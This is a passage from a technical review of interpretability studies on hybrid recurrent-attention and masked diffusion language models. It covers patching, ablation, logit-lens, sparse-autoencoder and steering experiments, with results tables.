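|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen, perplexity | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Falcon, perplexity | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Removing either attention or recurrence reduces MMLU to chance, but removing recurrence raises perplexity much more. The Qwen figures exaggerate this difference because removing recurrence meant deleting 18 of the model's 24 layers, including their MLPs. Deleting 18 random layers did even more damage. The first layer also has an outsized effect. When Borobia and colleagues deleted six random layers, perplexity rose to 204,370 in the one trial that deleted the first layer and averaged 350 in the other four. The Falcon comparison is cleaner because it leaves the MLPs in place. These experiments show that both parts matter, but they can't show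 what the recurrent layers do for retrieval.

### What the recurrent layers contribute

*Who Asks, Who Answers* addresses that question with a small dictionary task. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and asks for the value of one key. The prompt also supplies the start of the reply, so the value has to be the next token. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in eight groups, each with a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax-attention layer.

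The researchers first cut the network short at different depths and fed the result straight to the output layer. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they kept attention layer 19 (counting from 0), which raised it 67% of the way to the full model's accuracy. They call this layer the reader. Scores on knowledge tests instead rose gradually with depth. So far, the results fit the view that attention does the retrieving.

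They then removed one recurrent block at a time by setting its layers' outputs to zero, leaving the MLPs and all the attention layers in place. The logit gap in the table is the right value's logit minus an alternative value's logit. The last column is the share of the reader's attention that goes to the right dictionary entry.

| Block removed | Accuracy | Logit gap | Reader's attention to right entry |
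|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 23.8 | 0.83 |
| First block (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | close to 0 | 0.06 |
| Block before the reader (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 11.6 | 0.06 |

Retrieval therefore collapses without the first block, which the study calls the Encode block, even with every attention layer intact. When the researchers replaced this block with one linear map, applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. For this task, the block only has to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, which requires no recurrence. It does more in general language modeling, where the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

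Removing the block just before the reader draws the reader's attention away from the right entry, yet the model still answers every question correctly. To find out what the block does, the researchers took two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions, one about "banana" and one about "ginger", and copied the block's output at the final token from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. The model then gave banana's value in 99% of such pairs, and in 97% and 98% with two other prompt formats. Copying any other block's output had no effect. They call the block before the reader the Address block because its output determines which entry the reader looks up.

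The Address block mainly changes the reader's query, rather than the attention keys of the dictionary entries. To test this, the researchers recomputed the reader's attention with one of these taken from a normal run and the other from a run without the block. The reader selected the right entry on only about half of the prompts when the query came from the run without the block, but on every prompt when the keys did.

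The information reaches the block through its recurrent state. Copying the state from just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, while copying the block's input at the final token redirected none. The recurrent layers pick up the key as they process the question and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the reader uses it to find the value.

### Why removal and transplant disagree

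Removing the Address block changes none of the answers, but transplanting its output changes almost all of them. Removing it has no effect because attention layers 23 and 27 can also look up the value, and later recurrent blocks carry a weaker signal about which key the question named.

Suppose the Address block adds 5 to the score of the entry the prompt asks about, and the later blocks add 1. If the prompt asks about mango, mango scores 6 and ginger scores 0. Without the Address block, mango still wins by 1 to 0. If the experimenter instead replaces the block's output with its output from a ginger prompt, ginger wins by 5 to 1. Accuracy depends only on which entry wins, so removing the block looks harmless even though it cuts mango's lead from 6 to 1. In the real model, the change was visible in the logit gap and the reader's attention, but not in accuracy.

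Removing the block therefore shows only that the model can produce the answer without it. The block may still affect the answer when it is present. Backup name movers in GPT-2 create the same problem, so it isn't unique to hybrids.

How much backup there is depends on the model. The table gives averages over the three prompt formats for six Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Accuracy with Address blocks removed | Answers redirected by transplant |
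|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Transplanting the Address block redirects nearly every answer in both the smallest model and the 27B model. Removing it disrupts the smallest model but has little effect on the 27B model, so removal alone would make the block seem irrelevant there. Size isn't the whole explanation, because the 35B model, a mixture-of-experts design that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, has little backup. In the two largest models, several Address blocks guide different readers, and the researchers had to transplant them together to change the answer.

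Patching layers one at a time can also hide the effect. In the 9B model, transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, but transplanting all three together redirected 99%. A researcher who tested only single layers could easily have concluded that recurrence plays no part in choosing the entry.

### Moving blocks between model families

*Who Asks, Who Answers* also tests whether separately trained hybrids compute the address in the same way. Granite-4.0-H uses Mamba-2 where Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and only four of Granite's 40 layers are attention layers. The researchers fitted linear maps to translate activations between the two families, then replaced one model's Address block with the other's without changing either model's weights.

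The 1-billion-parameter Granite answered 1% of the questions correctly with its own block removed, and 92% with the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in its place. The reverse swap raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 30% to 95%. The linear maps alone can't explain these gains, because accuracy was at most 28% in either direction when a linear map replaced the block or when the donor block's recurrent outputs were set to zero.

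Swapping blocks between the two larger models worked better in one direction than the other. Granite's 7-billion-parameter model depends on two Address blocks with an attention layer between them. Qwen3.5-9B's single block could replace both, raising accuracy from 0 to 94%. Granite's two blocks, run one after the other, raised Qwen's accuracy only from 35% to 46%. The researchers measured Qwen's accuracy at layer 19, where the intact model scored 75%, to exclude backup from later readers. Two recurrent designs can therefore learn interchangeable computations, but the exchange works best when they divide the work into similar pieces.

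All these results come from short dictionaries, and models may handle other retrieval tasks differently. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorts a model's predictions by three known ways of finding an item: by its position, by the word paired with it, or by a direct pointer to it. In RecurrentGemma-2B and the 1-billion-parameter Granite, nearly half of the predictions fitted none of the three. The cause could be an unknown mechanism or the models' small size.

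### When the model has to work out the key

In the dictionary task, the question names the key. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) uses questions in which the model first has to find the key. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, answering "Where is the ball?" requires two lookups, first from the ball to Alice, whom the question doesn't mention, and then from Alice to the garden.

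The experimenters copy the residual stream at the final token from a donor story into a recipient story, choosing the stories so that each kind of content the copied state might hold leads to a different answer. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 places her in the office. The recipient story asks about a different object and places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen (in row 14) and Carol in the hall. If the copied state holds a finished answer, "office" should become more likely. If it holds the name Alice, "garden" should, and if it holds a row number, "kitchen" should. "Hall" serves as a baseline.

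In Nemotron-H, the effect on "garden" grew until the input of layer 40, the model's last attention layer. Across that layer it collapsed and the effect on "office" rose instead, as the model used the name to find the place. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the rise in the finished answer, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens. In all twelve transformers and hybrids tested, the largest conversion occurred at a layer that contains attention. The copied state also carried some information about the row, but the name had the stronger effect.

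Kale and colleagues tested what carries the name to that layer by replacing selected recurrent outputs in an Alice story with those from a Bob story. This moved part of the lookup from Alice's place to Bob's in all four hybrids where they tried it. Michalak and Abreu had also studied one of the four, RecurrentGemma-9B, so the disagreement about recurrence comes from the intervention rather than the choice of models. Removing attention, as Michalak and Abreu did, can't show which layers prepare its query.

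The experiment leaves open whether recurrent layers compute the name or only carry it. In all five hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, a linear probe's ability to read the name improved most across an attention layer. Finding Alice from the ball is also a lookup, so attention may perform both lookups while recurrent layers carry the result of the first to the second.

Retrieval can also continue after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory of the remaining recurrent layers with memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of the model choosing Alice's new place over her old one by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects and three showed none. The new place usually didn't become the model's first choice. Also skipping the last attention layer's update at the final token increased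 the share of stories in which it did by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H.

Architecture alone doesn't determine which models do this. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 shows the effect, but the 12B model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it does not. The effect also depends on the task. Nemotron-H read places but not numbers from this late memory.

### Facts from one store, language from the other

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two stores by running a model on some context, keeping either the attention cache or the recurrent state, discarding the other, and letting the model process a question as usual. Two tasks required exact retrieval, from a dictionary or from a position in a list. The others tested whether the model followed an instruction to answer in a given language or kept up a persona,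 such as a pirate. The table shows the clearest and weakest cases.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both stores | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-34B: both stores | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

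Retrieval results were almost the same in all nine models, but behavioural results varied more. The 7-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter Falcon models kept the persona better with the cache than with the state, so one can't assume that persona always depends on recurrence.

Discarding the cache or the state puts the model in a condition that didn't occur in training, which may cause some of the damage. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. Qwen3.5-4B answered every time with the value from the cache's context, in the language specified in the state's context. Falcon-H1-34B did so in about 72% of cases.

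A model can also report an instruction that it doesn't follow. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B correctly named the requested language in English 90% of the time, but gave the name in that language only 5% of the time, compared with 95% with only the state. The state also seems to preserve the gist of a text without its exact words. Qwen3.5-4B was given a list including "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had appeared. With only the state, it wrongly answered yes in 87% of such tests, compared with 10% for unrelated words. It made no such errors with only the cache.

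The timing of the interventions explains most of the apparent conflict between these findings and *Who Asks, Who Answers*, in which the recurrent state determines what the model retrieves. Afendulev and colleagues discarded the state after the dictionary but before the question, so the recurrent layers could still process the question and form the query. The Address experiments replaced the state after the question, which meant removing a state that already held the key. Discarding the state would probably do more harm if the question came before the dictionary.

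The late reading from memory in *The Key Handoff* is compatible with a state-only score of zero for a different reason. Kale and colleagues measured changes in the odds between two answers, while Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers. A shift in the odds too small to change the model's top answer would score zero on the exact-answer test. The studies also used different models and different kinds of value, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole gap.

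A software fault could also produce a false zero. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the model processes several tokens at once. In one model, Afendulev and colleagues found that restoring the state made no difference to the logits until they fed in the question one token at a time, when the largest difference was 12.1. Anyone who patches recurrent states needs to check that restoring the state changes the logits, because the model still produces fluent text despite the fault.

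### How training affects the division

Michalak and Abreu suspected that only the attention layers learn to retrieve during training. But Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, found that the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval in tiny hybrids with two attention layers and two recurrent layers of a type related to Gated DeltaNet. The models had to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces, and the recurrent layers dominated even across the longer gap. To measure each layer's contribution, the researchers replaced its output at the answer position with its output from a prompt containing a different digit. The task may favour the recurrent layers, since their state has to hold only five digits and the gap contains only spaces.

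When the researchers froze the recurrent layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose sharply. They attribute this to competition for the training signal. Once one kind of layer can retrieve, the model makes fewer retrieval errors, so the other kind has less to learn from. With the recurrent layers frozen, the gradients in the attention layers grew about tenfold. A higher share of examples with long gaps also shifted work towards the attention layers.

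*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a similar delay in hybrids that combine full attention with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the full-attention head that later specialised in retrieval began to train effectively only after roughly 1,500 steps. This happened earlier with smaller windows.

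Shen and colleagues then used freezing to train better language models with up to 1 billion parameters, keeping the recurrent layers frozen for a first stage about a tenth as long as the rest of training. In a 400-million-parameter hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, this raised the average score on recall tasks from 17.3% to 32.1%. Their largest model, which used the other recurrent layer, improved less, from 36.5% to 38.1%. In a 510-million-parameter model, retrieval depended on one attention head after ordinary training and on three after staged training. A retrieval circuit found in one hybrid may therefore not be present in another with the same architecture.

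Designers can also fix part of the division in advance. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used patching to find the transformer heads that matter most for retrieval. They kept full attention in those heads and converted the others to linear attention. With seven linear heads for every full-attention head, the model matched the long-context performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer. Training after the conversion could still move some of the retrieval work elsewhere in the model.

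## Can a diffusion model's activations be read and steered at every denoising step?

Recurrent and hybrid models store earlier text differently from transformers, but they still process each position once. A masked diffusion model processes every position again at each denoising step. LLaDA has 32 layers, so generating text in 64 steps produces 2,048 layer outputs per position. Researchers therefore have to choose which step to read as well as which layer, and whether to steer the model at one step or several.

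Activations also differ between masked and visible positions. A visible position starts from its token's embedding, while all masked positions start from the same mask embedding and the model predicts their tokens from the surrounding text. The training loss counts only the predictions at masked positions, so a prediction at a visible position may mean little.

### What a single step leaves out

Direct logit attribution still works within one step, because the logit is a sum of contributions from the components that wrote to the residual stream. But it takes the current canvas as given. Suppose the canvas reads "The capital of ___ is ___". The model fills the last blank with "Paris" in one step and the other with "France" in the next. Attribution in the later step may show that a head attended to "Paris" and raised the score of "France". That explains the later step correctly, but the sentence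 is about France because the model chose "Paris" in the earlier step, when both positions were blank.

Adding up the contributions from both steps wouldn't help, because between steps the sampling procedure turns scores into tokens and decides which positions to fill, and neither operation is a sum. If "Paris" beats "Rome" by 0.1 and one component added 0.2 to that lead, that component decided the subject of the sentence, but the later step's sum doesn't include its effect. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, point out that standard sampling also discards the activations after every step and passes on only the tokens.

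Autoregressive and diffusion models both build on tokens they chose earlier. In an autoregressive model, the causal mask means that one run over the finished text reproduces every activation behind every choice. A diffusion model makes its choices on partly filled sequences, which a run over the finished text doesn't reproduce. A researcher therefore has to save those sequences during generation, and has to patch across denoising steps to trace an effect from one step to the next.

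The same asymmetry limits interventions. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) shows that once a position has its final token, changing the activations there can't change that token. The change can only affect positions that are still masked, through attention.

### The logit lens over layers and steps

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and denoising step in four diffusion models. They measured agreement, the share of positions where the lens's top token matched the token the model eventually placed there. MDLM and SEDD each have 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and were trained on the same data with different loss functions. Dream has 7 billion parameters, which is close to LLaDA's size.

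The lens needs adjusting for three of the models, but not for LLaDA. MDLM and SEDD receive the noise level, roughly the share of the text that is masked, as an extra input that rescales and shifts their activations during layer normalisation. On MDLM, a lens that leaves this out never exceeds about 8% agreement, while one that applies the full output layer with the right noise level reaches 87%. On SEDD, the figures are 72% and 86%. Dream is built from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model whose output at each position predicts the next token. Dream keeps this arrangement, so the prediction for a position has to be read one position earlier.

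The table gives MDLM's agreement, in percent, with the noise level supplied.

| Layer (counting from 0) | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 11.3 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 37.9 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 60.1 | 86.9 |

Agreement grows gradually with depth and with the number of steps. Some of the growth over steps is automatic, because more positions become visible and the lens reads most visible tokens correctly from layer 5 onwards. At masked positions alone, agreement in the last layer rises from 3.6% to 53.1%, which is better evidence that the model predicts words before placing them. The starting figure is low because MDLM writes without a prompt, so an empty canvas contains nothing that could determine the eventual text, and not because the lens fails.

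SEDD behaves much like MDLM, but in the two large models agreement jumps late, at about layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues conclude that small models form predictions gradually and large ones abruptly.

The jump may reflect when a prediction becomes readable more than when the model forms it. Zhong and colleagues ran LLaDA on ten maths problems and found that activations changed little from one layer to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.930, although the output layer could decode only those from late layers. Zhou and colleagues' linear probe identified the sentiment of half-masked film reviews with 95.0% accuracy at layer 8 of Dream, long before the lens could decode its tokens. Researchers working on DiffusionGemma also had trouble with the logit lens at intermediate layers. A tuned lens, fitted separately for each layer and perhaps for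 each noise level, could help show whether predictions really form that suddenly.

Readings at visible positions can also be misleading. In Dream, agreement at these positions peaked at 97.6% halfway through generation and fell to 66.4% by the last step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it fell because nearly complete text is unfamiliar to the model. The drop doesn't alter the output, because the tokens are already fixed, but a monitor that decoded these positions late in generation would often report the wrong words.

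### Sparse autoencoders on half-masked text

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Top-K sparse autoencoders, which fix the number of active features, on six layers each of Dream and LLaDA. For comparison, it also trained matching autoencoders on two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features.

In an autoregressive model, every position in a text can serve as a training example for an autoencoder without further choices, but a diffusion model's activation at a position depends on how much of the text is masked and whether that position is masked. Wang and colleagues masked a random share of each text and trained one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on visible ones. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on activations from a wide range of masking rates, and their results suggest why the range matters. The activation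 of one sentiment feature in MDLM differed between positive and negative reviews by only 0.007 standard deviations when the text was nearly complete and by 0.170 when nearly everything was masked, so a search confined to complete texts would have missed this feature.

To measure reconstruction, Wang and colleagues used

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖²,

where x is the activation and x̂ the autoencoder's version of it. The score rose steadily as they allowed more active features, and deep layers needed more features than shallow ones to reach the same level. It is a generous measure because it divides by the activation's full squared length, not by its variance around the mean. An autoencoder that always returned the average activation could score well above zero.

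They tested the features' meaning with a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of a set of unmarked passages would also activate it. The interpretability score is the share of passages it classified correctly. Four examples show the range:

| Description of the feature | Score |
|---|---|
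| The letters "ht" | 1.00 |
| The Internet of Things | 0.929 |
| Single-letter variables in mathematical notation | 0.714 |
| The letter "e" | 0.286 |

The third score, 0.714, is no better than a judge would get by selecting no passages, because only four of the 14 activated that feature. The plain-language summary of *DLM-Scope* for the ICML 2026 conference mentions features for topics, languages and styles, but three of these four examples concern particular letters or symbols.

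A further test replaces the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures the change in prediction loss. In ordinary language models, the loss normally rises because the reconstruction discards information. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes fell, especially when few features were active. The cause is unclear, but the reconstruction may remove noise that the early layers pick up from partly masked text. The lower loss doesn't show that the features are faithful, although Wang and colleagues count it in the autoencoders' favour. The test is meant to check whether the reconstruction preserves the model's computation, and a model that predicts better after the replacement is computing something different.

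Retraining autoencoders for every version of a model would take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues therefore took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version. In the first five of the six layers tested, up to layer 23, they changed the loss about as much as autoencoders trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the last one, the base autoencoder raised the loss much more, particularly while the model was responding to instructions.

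### From one step to the next

Features at a position can change even when the token there doesn't. Wang and colleagues measured this in Dream by computing the Jaccard similarity between the sets of strongest features at consecutive steps. This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of four features share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

One experiment compared three rules for choosing which position to fill next, on 800 maths problems with one token placed per step. One rule chose positions at random, and the other two chose the positions where the model was most confident, using different measures of confidence. Random order solved 8% of the problems, and the confidence-based orders solved 56% and 59%. With the confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while features in the deep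 layers continued to change after the tokens were fixed. Features changed less overall with random order.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that these patterns could help predict which order will work well. Three orders are too few to establish that, and an order that yields mostly wrong solutions also yields different text, which would change the features anyway. Because features drift after a token is fixed, a feature reading at a visible position describes that position in the context of the current canvas and may be out of date a few steps later.

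Activations change only slightly from one denoising step to the next, at least in LLaDA, where Zhong and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99 between final-layer activations at consecutive steps. Reading only some of the steps might therefore miss little. But an average over positions can hide large changes at a few of them, and a safety-relevant feature could be such a small part of an activation that it can change without much effect on the similarity.

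Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the activations that standard sampling throws away are useful. They added a connection that lets the first layer attend to the previous step's final-layer activations, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base version of LLaDA improved from 64.8% to 79.2%. Part of that gain may come from fine-tuning the rest of the model, since training only the new connection gave 70.1%. The instruction-tuned version gained less, improving from 78.6% to 83.5% with full training and to 80.1% when only the connection was trained. With such a connection, the canvas would no longer be a complete record of what one step passes to the next, so an observer would also have to read the carried activations.

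### When the topic is settled

To find out when a model settles the general character of a text, Zhou and colleagues looked for features that distinguished sports news from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing. They tracked these features through 5,000 generated texts per model, keeping only texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the target category. They divided each run into blocks of steps and calculated how much of a feature set's total growth in activation occurred in each block.

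In MDLM's deepest tested layer, topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. Topic also settled early in SEDD. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment came in the first eighth of the run, but topic and style developed more gradually. In Dream, none of the three grew until the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Dream having started as an autoregressive model.

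This growth could simply reflect words appearing in the text, since a sports feature will respond once "midfield" is visible. Comparing masked with visible positions helps show whether features become active before the words appear. Early in MDLM's runs, the topic features were more active at masked positions than at visible ones, so the model had begun to represent the topic at positions it had not yet filled. Its sentiment features in layer 5 showed the opposite pattern and mostly responded to words already present, although those in layer 7 were also active in advance.

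In *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal*, Sedykh, Sorokin and Malykh (2026) studied the timing question as a way to reduce computation. They used a 12-layer masked diffusion model with 1,000 steps and replaced it with a 4-layer model for some of the steps. The table shows the GPT-2 perplexity of the text the models generated when continuing a passage of 256 tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

| Steps given to the small model | Perplexity |
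|---|---|
| None | 39.3 |
| First quarter | 40.9 |
| Second quarter | 43.2 |
| Third quarter | 42.6 |
| Last quarter | 41.4 |
| First and last eighths | 40.9 |
| All | 47.5 |

The middle steps depend most on the larger model. Sedykh and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 210 schedules. When they gave both models identical half-masked texts, the models' predictions differed most in the middle of the process.

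This result and MDLM settling its topic in the first 2% of steps can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. A small model can start a fluent text about as well as a large one, so replacing the large model in the early steps raises perplexity only slightly. The first words may still decide whether the text is about football or finance. Steps where the large model is hard to replace are good for studying its more demanding computations, but a monitor looking for a particular subject may need to read activations much earlier. These results come from small models, and Dream's late development suggests that the timing has to be measured separately for each model.

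### Steering at every step

A diffusion model discards its activations between denoising steps, so a vector added at one step affects later steps only if it changes a token. Researchers therefore usually add the vector at every step. Its effects accumulate through the tokens the model places, not in the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with steering an autoregressive model. They added the direction of one feature at a time during 30 denoising steps and measured how much more strongly the text expressed the feature's concept. The overall score is this concept gain plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in perplexity, so less fluent text scores lower. The table lists the concept gain and then the overall score. The two Dream columns show results for autoencoders trained on visible positions and on masked positions.

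| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, visible | Dream, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

Up to layer 14, steering moved Dream and Qwen towards the concept by about the same amount. Dream scored higher at layers 1 and 10 mainly because steering damaged its fluency less. Dream's clear advantage is in the deepest layer, where steering has almost no effect on Qwen. Steering Dream is most effective in that layer, but autoencoders trained on the base model stopped working there after instruction tuning, so they would probably have to be retrained.

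Zhou and colleagues argue that steering equally at every step wastes effort and damages the text. Their adaptive method varies the strength over time:

x′ = x + α w_t Σ_j δ_j d_j.

Here x is the residual stream, d_j is the direction that feature j writes, and δ_j is the difference in feature j's average activation between the two kinds of text. The sum runs over 20 features, and α sets the overall strength. The weight w_t depends on how much the features normally grow in the block of steps containing t. If four blocks contain 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the growth, their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0.

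An idealised calculation supports varying the steering strength between denoising steps. Let s_t be how far one unit of steering at step t shifts the text towards the target, and let the damage at that step be ½c_t α_t², where α_t is the strength used there. For a fixed total damage, the total shift is largest when α_t is proportional to s_t / c_t. Suppose there are two steps, both with c_t = 1, and s_t is 3 at the first and 1 at the second. Steering with strength 1 at both gives a shift of 4 and damage of 1. Strengths of 1.34 and 0.45 do the same damage but give a shift of 4.47. Varying the strength has no benefit if s_t / c_t is the same at every step.

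Zhou and colleagues can't measure s_t or c_t directly, so they use feature growth as a substitute. In three of the four models, attributes with more concentrated growth benefited more from the adaptive schedule, as predicted, although each ranking contains only three attributes.

They compared the method with steering at a constant strength and with several alternatives that don't use an autoencoder. These included adding the difference between average activations (a contrastive vector) and, in the two large models, asking for the desired attribute in the prompt. The table averages over topic, sentiment and style. It gives a classifier's confidence, in percent, that the text has the target attribute, then a language model's rating of fluency from 1 to 5.

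| Model | Unsteered | Autoencoder, constant | Autoencoder, adaptive | Contrastive vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 69.9 / 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 97.1 / 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 63.6 / 3.15 |
| Dream | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.5 / 2.96 | 54.1 / 3.57 |

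Adaptive steering gives more fluent text than constant steering in all four models, but it reduces control by 9 to 10 points in SEDD and LLaDA. When Zhou and colleagues compared runs with equal classifier confidence, the adaptive schedule had better quality in 82.2% of cases, but among runs of equal quality, it had higher confidence in only 46.7%. Confidence often reaches its ceiling under both schedules, which may explain the difference.

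The autoencoder isn't always worth using. In Dream, the contrastive vector gave almost as much control with clearly better fluency. Text can also be useless despite high classifier confidence, because a classifier can recognise sports vocabulary even when it doesn't form sentences. Adaptive steering towards sports in Dream reached 100% confidence with an average fluency of 1.19, and the rating guide describes a score of 1 as incoherent gibberish.

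Steering several attributes together at equal strength pushes the topic too hard, because topic features separate their two classes two to three times more sharply than sentiment features do. Zhou and colleagues compensated by scaling down the attributes that were easier to steer, which helped in most cases but not in SEDD. Steering also shifted attributes they weren't targeting, in MDLM by up to 57 percentage points with constant steering and 33 with the adaptive schedule.

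The best layer for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for steering it. In MDLM, probes for sentiment were most accurate at layer 8, but steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 for layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, which has the same architecture and training data but a different loss function, probes were more accurate in the later layers and steering also worked better there, with a change of 90.8 points for layers 8 to 10 and 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. The best layers to steer may therefore have to be found separately for each diffusion model, even when the architecture is the same.

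## Can facts and circuits be traced in a diffusion model?

Steering can change what a diffusion model writes without revealing how the model reaches an answer on its own. Activation patching is the usual way to find out. With a diffusion model, the experimenter has to choose which denoising step to patch and whether to measure the effect in that step or in the finished text. The experimenter also has to rethink how to corrupt the prompt.

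### One step or the whole trajectory

To trace a fact, a researcher first has to corrupt the input so that the model can no longer recall the fact. One method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, as in earlier work on GPT models. Another replaces the subject with the model's mask token. Unlike noisy embeddings, mask tokens appear throughout the model's training, but masking the subject also adds blanks to the text.

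The choice between one step and the whole trajectory matters most when the answer has several tokens. Suppose the prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is in", followed by three blanks. In the clean run, the model fills them with "New", "York" and "City", one per step from left to right. In the corrupted run, it can't identify the statue and starts with "San". The experimenter then copies a clean activation into the first step only. With made-up probabilities, a weak and a strong patch might have these effects:

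| Run | "New", step 1 | "San", step 1 | Word written | "York", step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.40 | 0.50 | San | 0.01 |
| Weak patch | 0.44 | 0.47 | San | 0.01 |
| Strong patch | 0.48 | 0.44 | New | 0.90 |

In the first step, the strong patch raises the probability of "New" by 0.08, only twice as much as the weak patch does. In the second step, the strong patch raises the probability of "York" by 0.89, while the weak patch has no effect.

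The patch has that later effect only through the word "New", because standard sampling keeps the tokens and discards the activations. If the experimenter forced the patched run to write "San", its second step would match the corrupted run's. Forcing the corrupted run's tokens therefore isolates the patch's effect within a step, while letting the model choose its own tokens measures the effect on the trajectory. A patch can also alter the trajectory by changing which blank the model fills first.

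### Two sites in a single pass

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts within a single pass. They compared LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with its autoregressive parent, Qwen2.5-7B. Of 1,209 facts, they kept those that each model completed correctly with a single token. They added noise to the subject, appended eight masks to the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first mask. They scored each restored activation by the percentage of the lost probability it brought back.

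All four models had the same two sites: an early one at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, that depended mainly on MLPs, and a late one at the answer position, in the upper layers, that depended mainly on attention. Patching had found effects at the same two positions in Mamba. The early site is more surprising in a diffusion model, where every position can attend to the whole subject, so the last subject token has no special access to it.

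The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence:

| Clean probability of the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That fits two-way attention, which lets other positions pick up the corrupted subject, so repairing one token repairs less of the computation. But a weak peak at one site doesn't show where the rest of the recall happens. The peak's location is well supported, because gradient attribution and MLP knockout ranked the layers of both diffusion models much as patching did, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.98.

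### What the subject position contains

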